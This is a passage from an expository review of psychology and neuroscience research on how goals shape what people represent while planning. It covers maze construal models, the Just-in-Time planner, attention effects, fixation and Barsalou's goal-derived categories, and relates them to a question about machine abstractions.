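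Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021), in *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, did vary the purpose. They asked 30 people to imagine that their cargo plane had crashed on a desert island and that they had saved 120 items from the wreck. Participants rated how useful each item would be for lighting a fire and for anchoring a boat. For example, a wooden chair burns well, while a safe makes a better anchor. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.12.

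The next day, the participants lay in a brain scanner and imagined using the items for one goal or the other. On some trials they also chose the better of two items. Their choices followed the ratings for the current goal and were unrelated to the ratings for the other one. Castegnetti and colleagues then compared the patterns of brain activity for different items while people were only imagining. In parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, items that were about equally useful for the current goal produced similar patterns. Two chairs could have similar patterns when the goal was an anchor and different ones when it was a fire. In visual areas, each item had its own pattern, which stayed much the same under both goals.

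This is good evidence that a change of purpose alone can reorganize part of a person's representation. The reorganization seems to be partial, because information about what the object is remains available elsewhere in the brain. People also did not completely discard the goal they were not pursuing. In some visual areas, overall activity also rose with an item's usefulness for the other goal, and with its price. Castegnetti and colleagues think that these values may have caught people's attention even though they were irrelevant to the task.

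Judging one object at a time is simpler than planning a route and gives people little opportunity to leave objects out. *Object-based attention during scene perception elicits boundary contraction in memory* describes an experiment with whole scenes. Two groups saw the same pictures, but one group searched each picture for a target object while the other tried to memorize it. Both groups then took a surprise test in which they drew as many of the scenes as they could. The searchers tended to crop the scenes, drawing a tighter view than they had seen. In these cropped drawings, objects were more likely to be missing the farther they had been from the target. The memorizers cropped less often, and when they did, their memory faded with distance from the centre of the picture instead.

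The task therefore changed which parts of the same picture people remembered. But an object next to the target does not necessarily help people find it. Searchers may have remembered the neighbouring objects only because attention spread to them from the target. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues found that attention spreads in this way from relevant obstacles to the ones beside them.

An experiment on rats comes closest to moving the goal within one maze. Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, recorded from the hippocampus, a brain region that maps space, while rats ran through the same maze under different arrangements of goals. The maps remained aligned across arrangements. Hippocampal activity also differed depending on the arrangement, but this barely interfered with the map. If human brains work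 similarly, a new goal may change what a person thinks about on a trip while leaving their knowledge of the town intact. Golipour and colleagues did not test whether the rats ignored irrelevant parts of the maze, and in none of these experiments were people asked about the same obstacles before and after the goal moved.

### Can people report what they planned with?

People hold a construal in mind while planning, but most of this evidence comes from what they said or remembered afterwards. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that memory is indirect evidence of the construal, and that reports of past awareness are even less direct.

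A reviewer asked da Silva Castanheira and colleagues why awareness ratings should count as a measure of attention. They replied that the ratings allowed comparison with Ho and colleagues' results and with research on consciousness, but that doesn't show the ratings are trustworthy. Their reanalysis supports the ratings better, because the obstacles one group rated high for awareness were also the ones that other groups remembered and uncovered. The ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with both recall accuracy and confidence, 0.76 with the chance of hovering, and 0.65 with hovering time. They would be unlikely to match such different measures so well if people were only guessing what they ought to have noticed.

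Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues also found that people steered through a maze faster on trials where their awareness ratings differed more from the model's predictions. This is harder to reconcile with the model, because if the ratings reflect the construal, and the model's construal is the best one to plan with, people should have been slower on those trials. They suggest that other factors, such as whether the relevant obstacles are all on one side, affect both awareness and speed. Nearly everyone solved the mazes quickly and by a short route, so speed may not be a sensitive measure of how good a plan was.

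*Looking to Score* (Taya, Windridge and Osman, 2012) gives more reason for caution about people's reports of what they attend to. Twenty people watched clips of a tennis match, first with no aim and later to judge who had won the point. Another twenty watched with no aim throughout. After each clip, everyone ranked nine things, such as the ball, the net and the umpire, by how much attention they had paid to them. On clips that appeared in both parts, the people who had to judge the point ranked the net and court lines higher when judging, and the umpire, ball boys and girls, and audience lower. But their eye movements showed no corresponding change in the size of the jumps, the time between jumps or how closely different people's gaze agreed.

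Taya and colleagues conclude that a goal can change people's beliefs about their attention without changing where they look. Participants may have reported what they thought someone judging the point should watch. But attention can move while the eyes stay still. In da Silva Castanheira and colleagues' experiment, 35 people kept their eyes on the centre of the maze while planning and still reported being more aware of relevant obstacles. None of Taya and colleagues' three eye-movement measures counts how often participants looked at a court line.

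Memory tests don't rely on people's beliefs about their own attention, but what people recall depends on their purpose when they recall it as well as on what they took in. Anderson and Pichert (1977), in *Recall of Previously Unrecallable Information Following a Shift in Perspective*, had students read a story about two boys who skip school and spend the day at one boy's home. Some read it as a burglar would and others as a homebuyer would. The house had expensive bicycles, which would interest a burglar, and a leaking roof, which would interest a buyer. After writing down what they remembered, some students switched to the other perspective and tried again. They recalled details they had left out the first time, so those details had already been in memory.

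Baillet and Keenan (1986), in *The role of encoding and retrieval processes in the recall of text*, repeated the experiment with a delay. People who switched perspective straight away showed the same shift, but those who switched after a week still recalled more of what had suited their original perspective. A reader's purpose therefore has a lasting effect on what they remember, even though an immediate test can miss some of what they took in.

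Ho and colleagues asked participants about each maze right after they finished it, when they probably still had their route in mind. Someone who failed to recognize an irrelevant obstacle might have recognized it after thinking about a different route. This is less of a concern in the hovering experiment, because participants couldn't plan around the exact shape of an obstacle they had never uncovered. But uncovering obstacles takes effort, so people may leave out more than they would if they could see the whole maze at once.

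## How do people find a good simplification without first solving the whole problem?

A value-guided planner simplifies a task to save effort, but finding the best simplification can take more effort than it saves. The value of a construal is $U(\pi_c) - |c|$, and to work out $U(\pi_c)$ the planner has to follow the plan through the real task, with every obstacle in place. To learn that the crossing is worth thinking about, the cyclist has to work out how the trip would go with the crossing there, which already means thinking about it. Following one plan through the whole town is easier than finding the best route, but the planner has to do this for every construal it compares, and a maze with seven obstacles has 128. Chen and colleagues, who credit the point to Russell and Wefald (1991), conclude that it would be less taxing to keep every obstacle in mind from the start.

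In *Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial*, Ho suggests reducing the work by searching through the construals step by step, from the empty one towards the full one, and settling for a good approximation. If the best construal contains two of the seven obstacles, a planner who starts with the smallest construals will reach it within 29 attempts, though each attempt still means following a plan through the full maze. Experience can also help, since someone who has often waited at level crossings may treat them as important without any calculation. But Chen and colleagues doubt that such learned estimates carry over easily to new tasks, and the people in the maze experiments had no trouble with mazes they had never seen.

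### Adding obstacles as they come up

Chen and colleagues' own solution, the Just-in-Time model, never scores a construal at all. It takes its name from a practice in logistics and computing of putting off a job until somebody needs the result. The planner begins a maze with only the goal, the central walls and the circle it has to move in mind. It then repeats these steps:

1. It imagines moving one square along a route to the goal that looks clear given its present construal.
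2. It looks at the next square of that route in the actual maze, which is still in view.
3. If an obstacle fills that square, it adds the obstacle to the construal.
4. It may forget obstacles that it added earlier. The longer an obstacle has gone unused, the more likely the planner is to have lost it.
5. If it has just added an obstacle, it finds a new route from the square it has reached in imagination.

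Planning stops when the imagined circle reaches the goal, and the construal is whatever the planner still has in memory. Chance affects both the routes and the forgetting, so Chen and colleagues run the model many times. Their prediction for an obstacle is the proportion of runs in which it ends up in the construal.

To find a route, the planner uses a noisy version of A*, a standard search method that extends whichever partial route looks most promising. The probability that it continues the search from square $n$ is

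$$P(n) \propto \exp\{-(\alpha_d\, d(n) + \alpha_h\, h(n))\},$$

where $d(n)$ is the number of steps it takes to reach $n$, and $h(n)$ is the number of steps from there to the goal if nothing stood in the way. The two weights, $\alpha_d$ and $\alpha_h$, determine how strongly the planner favours squares near its starting point and squares near the goal. Among equally good routes it prefers one that keeps going straight, because pressing the same key again is easier than switching to another.

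Suppose the cyclist is looking at a live map that shows closed gates and roadworks. The cyclist imagines taking the direct road to the office, gets as far as the crossing, sees on the map that the gate is down, and finds another route over the bridge. The construal now includes the crossing but not the roadworks, because the imagined trip never goes near them. The cyclist has formed this construal without comparing it with another.

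In this account, the goal still influences what the cyclist notices, but indirectly, by determining where the imagined trip goes. A cyclist going to the library would notice the roadworks instead.

The result also depends on which route the cyclist happens to imagine first. A cyclist who starts with the bridge will reach the office in imagination without encountering the closed gate. If the model starts with the direct road in seven runs out of ten, the crossing enters the construal with probability 0.7, ignoring forgetting. In the value-guided model, the probability was 0.95 regardless of which route came first, because the closed gate makes the direct road worse whether or not the cyclist considers taking it.

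### What the method saves

Chen and colleagues compared four planners on 40 randomly generated mazes with five to ten obstacles each. One followed the Just-in-Time model, one used a version of value-guided construal, one kept every obstacle in memory, and one used a random construal. They rated a planner higher for taking a shorter route, searching fewer squares and keeping fewer obstacles in memory. They then varied how much search and memory counted in the rating.

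The Just-in-Time planner performed best for most combinations of weights. Value-guided construal performed best only when searching carried no penalty and holding obstacles in mind carried a small one, as one would expect from the paradox. When the penalty was large for searching and small for holding obstacles in mind, the best policy was to keep everything in mind, presumably because a planner that does so never has to start again.

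On average, the Just-in-Time planner also represented fewer obstacles than the value-guided one. In the most extreme maze, the best value-guided construal contained every obstacle, while the Just-in-Time planner ended up with about half. Part of this gap arose because the value-guided planner had to form one construal at the start and keep it. If it left out an obstacle and later ran into it, it could keep pushing against that obstacle forever, so it had to include anything that might trap it. The Just-in-Time planner could go another way. A value-guided planner that could revise its construal along the way might have closed some of the gap.

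### Two models and the same mazes

The two models differ in how a construal forms but often predict similar contents. Chen and colleagues fitted both to the nine measures from the original maze experiments, using the variant of value-guided construal that can be revised. The Just-in-Time model correlated better with people's behaviour on all nine, but only slightly better on recall accuracy (0.95 against 0.93). The two models' predictions correlated at 0.95 with each other, so the recall data could hardly have distinguished between them.

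The difference between the two models was much larger when people had to uncover obstacles with the mouse. In the original mazes, the Just-in-Time model's predictions of how likely people were to uncover each obstacle had a correlation of 0.88 with their behavior, compared with 0.65 for value-guided construal. In the mazes with relevant obstacles far from the path, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.74.

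However, uncovering obstacles one by one suits the Just-in-Time model. Participants couldn't work out beforehand which hidden obstacles mattered, so they had to imagine a route and check what was in the way. People who can see the whole maze at once might plan differently.

Some of the fitted parameter values are also hard to interpret. For six of the nine measures, the best value of $\alpha_h$ was negative, which, taken at face value, means the planner prioritizes squares far from the goal over squares near it. Few people would plan a route that way, and some of the model's success may come from exploring more of the maze than a person trying to reach the goal would.

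### Bumpers that make no difference

A better test needs objects for which the models make opposite predictions. Chen and colleagues created such objects for a task in which people see a still picture of a ball above an array of bumpers and predict where the ball will land.

They first had 220 people do the task with ordinary arrays. After a third of the trials, participants saw one bumper in both its original position and a slightly shifted one, and had to indicate which was right and how sure they were. In the Just-in-Time model, a bumper enters the construal when the imagined ball comes close to it. This model's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with recall, compared with 0.82 for value-guided construal. Again the two models made similar predictions, but the Just-in-Time model explained some of what value-guided construal had missed, while the reverse was almost never true.

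Experiment 2B tested 50 new people on arrays designed to make the models' predictions differ. Participants had to choose which of the five buckets that now made up the ground the ball would fall into. Half of the test arrays contained a bumper that the ball was certain to hit but that didn't affect the answer, because the other bumpers would send the ball into the same bucket without it.

The other half contained a bumper that the ball would hit only about half the time, depending on small differences in how it fell. Hitting the bumper would send the ball into a different bucket.

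If the value-guided model is right, people should leave out the bumper that the ball is certain to hit, because it doesn't affect the answer, and remember the one that the ball might hit, because it could change the answer. If the Just-in-Time model is right, they should remember the first bumper best, because every simulation runs into it, and the second only moderately well, because about half of the simulations miss it.

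People's recall matched the Just-in-Time model's predictions, with a correlation of 0.84. The correlation for value-guided construal was −0.65, so people tended to remember best the bumpers that it leaves out. Chen and colleagues had set both models' parameters on the earlier arrays and did not adjust them, so easier tuning can't explain the Just-in-Time model's better fit. They chose these bumpers because the models disagree about them. The models agree about most objects, so the negative correlation does not mean that value-guided construal is usually wrong.

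Value-guided construal is a model of planning, but participants here had no actions to choose, so Chen and colleagues had to supply their own measure of utility. They based it on how closely a prediction made with only some of the bumpers matches one made with all of them. The model would probably have failed with a different measure too, because a bumper that can't change the bucket has no value if only the bucket counts.

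Two further experiments with 100 people each make it less plausible that people remembered these bumpers only because their eyes followed the ball's likely path. In one, some of the bumpers were just background, and the ball would pass through them. People remembered solid bumpers better than background ones in the same positions. The difference was clearest for bumpers that the ball would reach early, and it disappeared for those it would never reach.

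The other experiment used pairs of teleporters. A ball that touched the entrance reappeared at the exit and kept falling, while a ball that touched the exit fell through it. Swapping the entrance and exit barely changed the picture but sent the ball a different way. People chose the right position for an object 69% of the time when the ball hit it, but did no better than chance when the swap made the ball miss it.

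This comes close to the comparison missing from the maze experiments, because the same object in the same place was memorable in one version but not in the other. However, the versions differed in the ball's path, not in what people were trying to do.

People therefore seem to remember the objects they encountered in their simulation, even those that made no difference to the outcome. This is reasonable, because one simulation is enough to learn that the ball will hit a certain bumper, but learning that the bumper doesn't matter would require a second simulation without it. The Just-in-Time model avoids this extra work.

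The "only" in premise 2 is too strong. In Experiment 2B, people kept a detail that their goal did not require. They can also miss a necessary detail if the simulation happens to go another way. The results better fit a weaker version of the premise, in which people leave out what they don't encounter while imagining how to reach their goal.

Chen and colleagues note that their tasks are simpler than most real-life situations. The scenes stay in view, and nothing moves until planning ends. An object matters only if the circle or the ball reaches it, and participants know from the start what to follow. In a familiar place, people may recall useful landmarks before they simulate anything. Someone planning a trip across their home town might therefore start with a ready-made construal and add details as they go.

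### Where attention falls

In a maze, the Just-in-Time planner inspects one square at a time, but people see a whole region at once. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues examined whether an obstacle's surroundings affect how likely people are to include it in a construal. They reanalysed the awareness ratings from the 323 people in the first two maze experiments and ran a new laboratory experiment with 35 people.

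They predicted a person's awareness rating for each obstacle from the same person's ratings of the other obstacles, ordered from nearest to farthest. In the first data set, awareness of an obstacle rose with awareness of its two nearest neighbours (coefficients of 0.26 and 0.29) and fell with awareness of the two farthest (−0.13 for both). The pattern held in all three data sets and remained after they accounted for the predictions of value-guided construal. People apparently notice irrelevant obstacles next to relevant ones and overlook relevant obstacles among irrelevant ones.

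Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues compare this to a spotlight that lights up everything within a certain distance. Simulation might also explain some of the pattern, since an imagined route that runs into one obstacle is likely to pass close to its neighbours. The researchers leave combining the two accounts to future work, and suggest that attention may first narrow the candidates and simulation then select from them.

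The next finding is harder to explain by simulation. The new experiment used mazes with three obstacles on each side of the vertical midline. In half of the mazes, the relevant obstacles were mostly on one side. Participants studied each maze for six seconds with their eyes fixed on the centre, and then steered through it after the obstacles had vanished. Their awareness ratings followed the value-guided model more closely when the relevant obstacles were mostly on one side, whether left or right.

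Dividing the mazes into top and bottom halves produced no consistent effect. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues think the layout of the visual cortex may be responsible. Two neighbouring points on either side of the vertical midline can be far apart in the cortex, which may make it easier to ignore distractions on the other side. If so, what a person leaves out of a plan depends partly on anatomy that has nothing to do with the goal. Favouring one side doesn't always help. In three of the twelve one-sided mazes, people on average attended to the wrong side.

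Adding a spotlight to the value-guided model improved its fit in all three data sets, by 85, 203 and 71 points on the Bayesian information criterion, where a difference of ten points is usually considered strong evidence. In the new experiment, the improvement came entirely from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides. The spotlight worsened the fit for one-sided mazes by 42 points, so a fixed spotlight is at best a rough description of how attention works.

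People also differed in stable ways. Some concentrated on one half of the screen even when the relevant obstacles were on both. How strongly a person did this in one-sided mazes correlated at 0.88 with how strongly they did it in the others. People whose awareness spilled over more to neighbouring obstacles also tended to have sparser construals, giving high ratings to a few obstacles and low ratings to the rest. So two people with the same goal can simplify the same maze differently, and will probably differ in a similar way on the next one.

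These tendencies may also help explain the surprising result that people moved faster when their awareness departed from the value-guided model. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues found that people solved one-sided mazes faster and by more direct routes. In a reply to a reviewer, the researchers suggest that someone who is quick to focus on one side may both finish sooner and depart further from the model's construal.

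That could be true of individual people, but it doesn't fully explain the result. One-sided mazes were also where ratings agreed best with the model, which on its face should link speed to agreement. It does seem clear that a construal can be worse by the model's standard without slowing anyone down.

### Sticking with an old simplification

Habit can preserve a simplification after it has stopped being useful. In a classic experiment, the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. As Mark Ho explains in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people try other things, such as melting the candle onto the wall. They know a box can be tacked to a wall, and they accept the solution as soon as they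 see it, but they have been thinking of the box as a container for tacks.

In *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, Ho, Cohen and Griffiths recreated this kind of fixation with mazes whose obstacles were notched blocks. A person could keep track of the notches or, more simply, think of each block as solid. Ho compares this to how hardly anyone on the way to work thinks of a building as more than a large object to go around, even though it has rooms and corridors that one might be able to walk through.

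In one study, 377 people solved twelve training mazes and then eight test mazes in which a notch could serve as a shortcut. Those who had learned to ignore the notches went on ignoring them when they became useful. Ho reports a coefficient of −1.90 for the effect of the training, with a standard error of 0.17. If this is on the log-odds scale, the usual one for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether someone takes a shortcut, the training reduced the odds to about a seventh. The effect weakened somewhat as people solved more mazes.

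Ho, Cohen and Griffiths then compared computer models of what people did. The best model included a penalty for keeping track of the notches and another for switching between the two ways of representing the blocks. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* reports that these two penalties explained people's good routes, bad routes and reaction times across this study and another with 294 people. The result supports the earlier prediction that a cyclist may keep an old construal if the gain from changing it is too small. It also means that two people with the same goal and the same maze may represent the maze differently because of what they did shortly before.

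Leaving out a notch is harder to correct than leaving out an obstacle. People eventually run into an obstacle they forgot, in imagination or in fact, and can add it then. But they never try to go through a block they think is solid, so they don't discover the notch. The Just-in-Time model doesn't solve this problem, because its planner looks only at squares on a route it is already considering. This may be why fixation lasts when many other oversights get corrected.

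### Choosing where to stop on the way

People also simplify a task by dividing it into parts, which raises the same paradox. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, describe someone who walks from work to the post office via a familiar café because two short trips are easier to plan than one long one. A good stopping point saves more planning than it adds walking, but finding the best set of stopping points by brute force takes more computing than solving the task. They had 806 people learn their way around 30 small networks of places and then say where they would stop on the way from one place to another. This tradeoff fitted the answers better than two rival theories of what an ideal planner would do, but a rule of thumb, choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes, fitted them better still. People could approximate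 this rule without much calculation by remembering which places they often pass through. Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, found similar behaviour when people built towers out of virtual blocks. Participants preferred to start with parts that were easier to plan, and seemed to take into account how hard the rest of the tower would then be.

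Human simplifications therefore depend on human vision, memory and habit as well as on the goal. This complicates the argument about machines, because people who understand one another's representations share much more than their goals. They see and forget in similar ways, and have often learned the same shortcuts. A machine could pursue exactly the same goal as a person and still leave out different things, because it lacks human vision and a person's memory of earlier mazes.

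## How do people form categories that serve a single goal?

People simplify problems by leaving things out, but also by treating very different things as interchangeable because they would do the same job. Someone who needs to prop a door open may consider a chair, a dictionary and a bag of potatoes, even though one is furniture and another is food. The two models of maze planning don't cover this kind of simplification, since their planners choose which obstacles to think about but never treat two obstacles as one. A program trained on reward can also group situations that look nothing alike, so grouping allows a closer comparison between people and machines.

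### Categories that ignore how features cluster

Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, studied categories that people make up on the spot for a goal, such as things to sell at a garage sale. These *ad hoc categories* don't follow the *correlational structure* of the world, which is the way features cluster. An animal with feathers, for example, probably flies and builds nests, and probably doesn't have gills. A *taxonomic category* such as birds follows one of these clusters, so its members resemble one another and differ from fish or vehicles. Things to take from a burning house don't form such a cluster. Barsalou's examples include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket, and a dog has much more in common with a fox than with a stereo.

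The other defining feature of an ad hoc category is that people have no representation of it in memory, because they rarely or never think of it. They can form one through repeated use. Someone who goes camping every month knows by heart what to pack, even though a tent and a tin opener are still dissimilar. *Goal-derived category* is the broader term for any category that serves a goal and cuts across correlational structure, whether new or well established.

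### Agreeing on examples that are hard to think of

Taxonomic categories such as furniture have better and worse examples. People think a chair is a better example than a bookcase, and they are unsure whether a radio is furniture at all. Psychologists call how good an example something is its *typicality*. A group of things that share only a use might instead be a plain list, in which every item counts equally.

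In Experiment 1, Barsalou tested whether ad hoc categories have the same structure. Twelve students read short stories that each gave someone a goal. In one, Roy has double-crossed the Mafia in Las Vegas and needs to avoid being killed. The students saw six options, circled the ones that belonged to the category and ranked all six from best example to worst. Their rankings agreed at 0.87 on average, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Much of this agreement came from separating sensible options, such as moving to the mountains of Mexico, from hopeless ones, such as staying put. Agreement on the clear members alone was 0.54, which is more direct evidence that people order the members in similar ways. Barsalou also included eight borderline options, such as moving to Reno. The students were divided over whether five of these belonged, but they ranked the sets that contained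 borderline options just as consistently as the others.

Experiment 2 compared nine ad hoc categories, such as things that can float and ways to make friends, with nine taxonomic ones, such as fruit and tools. Twenty people wrote down the first four examples of each that came to mind. Barsalou chose six examples per category, ranging from the most common answer to ones that only one person gave. Twelve new people rated how typical each example was, and another 12 ranked the examples by typicality. The *intraclass correlation*, which estimates how closely one person's ratings match another's, averaged 0.56 for the ad hoc categories and 0.50 for the taxonomic ones. For the rankings, it averaged 0.54 and 0.57, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so people agreed about typicality roughly equally in both kinds of category.

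People agreed much less when they had to think of the examples themselves. The 80 answers for each category included an average of 37 different examples for ad hoc categories and 20 for taxonomic ones. The most popular example came from 56% of people for an ad hoc category, compared with 84% for a taxonomic one. People were also slower to think of examples of ad hoc categories. In 15 seconds, another group of 12 people wrote down an average of 4.22 examples for each ad hoc category and 5.67 for each taxonomic one.

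Barsalou explains this by distinguishing two mental processes. People judge an example by comparing it with a concept of the category, which works just as well if the concept is new. Producing an example relies on links in memory from the category to its members, which take repeated use to build.

The ad hoc categories may also have been larger, since more things have a smell than are fruit, and people who choose from a larger set will agree less often. Barsalou replies that if size were the whole explanation, there should be steadily fewer examples at each higher level of agreement. But the taxonomic categories had an average of 1.21 examples named by at least 16 of the 20 people, and only 0.77 named by 11 to 15. A few examples seem to be so familiar that nearly everyone thinks of them, and no ad hoc category had an example that popular. This is good evidence that familiarity matters, though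 size may still explain part of the difference.

Experiment 3 tested memory more directly. Thirty-six students, in three groups, each tried to learn 48 words that appeared in 12 sets of four. One group saw labelled taxonomic categories, such as "vegetables" followed by "potato", "corn", "celery" and "spinach". A second group saw ad hoc categories with labels such as "can fall on your head". The third saw unrelated words with a row of Xs in place of a label. Barsalou matched the three lists for how common the words were and how easy they were to picture. After three minutes on another task, everyone wrote down all the words they could remember. The two groups that had seen labels then saw them again and had a second try.

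| | Taxonomic | Ad hoc | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words recalled without labels | 58% | 42% | 33% |
| Words recalled with labels | 73% | 59% | – |
| Sets with at least one word recalled, out of 12 (without labels) | 9.42 | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| Words recalled from each of those sets, out of 4 (without labels) | 2.94 | 2.72 | 2.15 |
| Wrong words added (without labels) | 2.42 | 0.92 | 1.08 |

People were no more likely to recall something from an ad hoc category than from a random set of words. Both groups remembered at least one word from 7.33 of the 12 sets on average. But once people had recalled one word from an ad hoc category, they recalled more of the others than people did from a random set. The label had helped them connect the words, even though they had probably never grouped them before.

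The same explanation fits the words people recalled by mistake. A well-practised category such as vegetables is strongly linked to its members, including those that weren't on the list, so it may bring "carrot" to mind. Ad hoc categories led to fewer of these errors. But a 2020 study that Barsalou cites in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science found that goal-derived categories produce false memories as readily as taxonomic ones. The results may differ because some goal-derived categories are well established, while Barsalou had tried to choose categories that people seldom use.

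Some of the category choices are questionable. For example, Experiment 3 treated "can be eaten" as an ad hoc category, though people think about food every day. This probably strengthens the results, because a familiar category on the ad hoc list should have narrowed the gap in recall. A more serious limitation is that participants in Experiments 2 and 3 had no goal that the categories would serve. For example, they rated or memorized things that float, but they didn't need to cross a river. These two experiments are therefore better evidence about how people handle unfamiliar categories than about how they use categories to reach a goal. Experiment 1 comes closer because its stories supplied goals, but those goals belonged to the characters rather than the participants.

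### Why the best example may be unlike the rest

In a taxonomic category, an example is usually more typical if it has more *family resemblance*, which is its average similarity to the other members. Dogs are more typical mammals than dolphins because they have more in common with other mammals. The members of an ad hoc category barely resemble one another, so people who agree on which ones are typical must be judging typicality in some other way.

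Barsalou proposes that people use the same comparison for both kinds of category but compare examples with a different sort of concept. The comparison follows a formula by the psychologist Amos Tversky. If $X$ is the set of features of an example and $K$ is the set of features in the concept, their similarity is

$$\mathrm{sim}(X, K) = w_1 f(X \cap K) - w_2 f(X \setminus K) - w_3 f(K \setminus X),$$

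where $f$ measures how important a set of features is and the three $w$'s are weights. In words, an example gains similarity from the features it shares with the concept and loses it for each feature that only one of them has. For a category such as birds, $K$ contains the features that most members share. For things not to eat on a diet, Barsalou suggests that $K$ contains only "edible" and "high in calories", and that every other feature has an effective weight of zero. Whether a food is crunchy or comes from a cow then makes no difference to how good an example it is.

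An *ideal* is a feature value that would best serve the goal. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories. An ideal can be far from the average member. Suppose five foods on someone's diet have 10, 70, 80, 110 and 130 calories a serving. The average is 80, so if calories were the only feature, family resemblance would make the 80-calorie food the best example and the 10-calorie food the worst. Ranked by closeness to the ideal, the 10-calorie food comes first and the 130-calorie food last. An ideal can determine the order even if few or no members reach it, as with diet foods, since hardly any food has zero calories.

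Barsalou tested these two predictors against each other. Two studies in his 1981 dissertation found that family resemblance had no relation to typicality in categories that cut across correlational structure. His 1985 article, which he summarizes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, also examined ideals. In goal-derived categories, examples were more typical the closer they came to the ideal, and family resemblance again did not predict typicality. In taxonomic categories, both predicted typicality. For example, people judged how typical a vegetable was partly by how much it resembled other vegetables and partly by how nutritious it was.

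People also judged an example to be more typical of a goal-derived category the more often they had encountered it as a member of that category. This effect is harder to attribute to the goal. A dieter may see lettuce as a more typical diet food than cucumber partly because dieters eat it more often, even if cucumber would suit the diet just as well. Experience therefore affects goal-derived categories, as it does construals.

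Premise 2 of the argument from human planning is that people keep only the distinctions their goals require. The results on ideals support this premise in a way that the maze experiments could not. A dieter who cares only about calories treats a cup of broth and a stick of celery as the same if they have equally few calories, although they differ in nearly every other way. This is abstraction in the full sense, and a program such as MuZero can do something similar when it gives two different positions the same hidden state.

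But the resemblance is limited, because typicality judgements show only what people consider when making them. A dieter who rates the broth and the celery equally still knows that the broth is a liquid. The brain-scanning study by Castegnetti and colleagues also suggested that people retain such knowledge. People seem to add a grouping for the current goal to what they already know about the objects, while MuZero's training gives it no reason to keep any other description.

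### Filling the gaps in a plan

In 1983 Barsalou considered it one of the hardest problems about ad hoc categories to explain how a goal determines which features go into the concept. A dieter's concern with calories is easy to understand, but most goals do not come with a single obvious number. Barsalou's answer, from a 1991 chapter called *Deriving categories to achieve goals*, is that people build the concept while filling in a plan. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry illustrates the process with someone in Glasgow who wants to go on holiday:

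1. The person calls up a *frame* for trips, which is a general outline of what a trip involves. It has *attributes* to fill in, such as the location, the transport and the things to pack.
2. The person turns to one attribute, such as the location. At this point almost any place would fit.
3. The person adds a *constraint*, which a place must meet. In this case, it has to be possible to get there by train.
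4. The person adds an *optimization*, which makes some of the remaining places better than others. The journey should have as few stops as possible.
5. The attribute now works as a concept and picks out a category of suitable places, such as Inverness, London, Brussels and Paris.
6. The person chooses one of them, say Inverness, and fills in the next attribute in the same way.

The optimization in step 4 has the same role as an ideal. A direct train would be best, so places that take fewer stops to reach are better examples of the category. Because the order comes from what the person wants, an ad hoc category can have one as soon as someone forms it, without any experience of the category as a whole.

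In Barsalou's account of ad hoc categories, a person starts with the concept and then looks for members. Taxonomic categories are usually said to form in the reverse order, as when a child meets many birds and gradually notices what they share.

People may find members of such a category through what Barsalou calls a generate-test procedure. Someone who wants to watch the sunset over dinner has no stored list of suitable restaurants, but they can go through familiar categories, such as local Indian and seafood restaurants, and check each restaurant for large windows and a clear view to the west. This would help explain why people in Experiment 2 took longer to find examples, since each one needs checking, and why their answers varied, since they start from different familiar categories. If someone repeats the search often enough, direct links form in memory and the checks become unnecessary.

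A frame also connects a plan to things in the world, a point Barsalou develops further in the 2021 chapter *Categories at the interface of cognition and action*. The attribute "things to pack" is part of a plan, and the ad hoc category links it to objects in a bedroom, such as the shirt and the toothbrush, by determining which objects can fill it.

This account explains how a concept could come about, but it doesn't predict which one a person will form. The six steps would also allow another traveller to start with the cost of a hotel. Barsalou writes in the 2026 encyclopedia entry that relatively little is known about ad hoc categories, and that computational models of how people construct them would be a significant contribution. The account also doesn't explain where the frame comes from. It takes the frame's familiar parts as given, as the value-guided construal model does with its list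 of obstacles.

### Grouping options and dropping causes

Choosing a construal and forming an ad hoc category both involve selecting what is relevant to a goal, but they simplify different parts of a task. A construal leaves out causes, such as the roadworks, which simplifies the transition function $P$. An ad hoc category groups options. The traveller in Glasgow still understands how trains work in the ordinary way but considers only four destinations, and treats them as alternatives for the same slot in the plan. This is closer to narrowing the set of actions $A$, which the construal model does not change.

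A planner therefore needs both a category that serves the goal and a simplified representation of the task. After forming the category of places to visit, the traveller still has to imagine the journey to Inverness, and may leave out the platform café but remember that the last train leaves at six.

Forming a category can also be easier than finding the best construal, because it doesn't always require following whole plans through the real task. The traveller can check whether a train goes to Brussels without planning a holiday there. But checking options one at a time can miss how they work together. A phone charger is worth packing only if the phone is coming too, so whether it belongs in the category of things to pack depends on what else the traveller is taking.

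A category that is too narrow can also be as hard to correct as people's habit of treating the notched blocks in a maze as solid. A traveller who considers only places with a railway station may never learn that they could have reached a better place by ferry.

Ad hoc categories are a stronger example than construals for the argument about machines. A construal contains a selection of ordinary objects, so it would hardly seem foreign to anyone. An ad hoc category does not follow the clusters into which the world's features fall, yet people form such categories all the time and largely agree on the best examples. So an abstraction can differ greatly from the natural groupings of things without being alien to people, provided they know the goal. Without the goal, they often struggle to say what the members have in common. However, the members of an ad hoc category are still familiar things,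 and the members of a machine's category may not be.

### Does practice at grouping help people solve problems?

If people use ad hoc categories to make plans, getting better at forming them should help people solve problems that require an unusual plan. In Duncker's candle problem, for example, people have to put the tack box in the category of things that could hold a candle on a wall. In *When shoes become hammers*, Chrysikou (2006) argued that success in problem solving generally depends on the ability to form such categories, and tested the idea in two training experiments.

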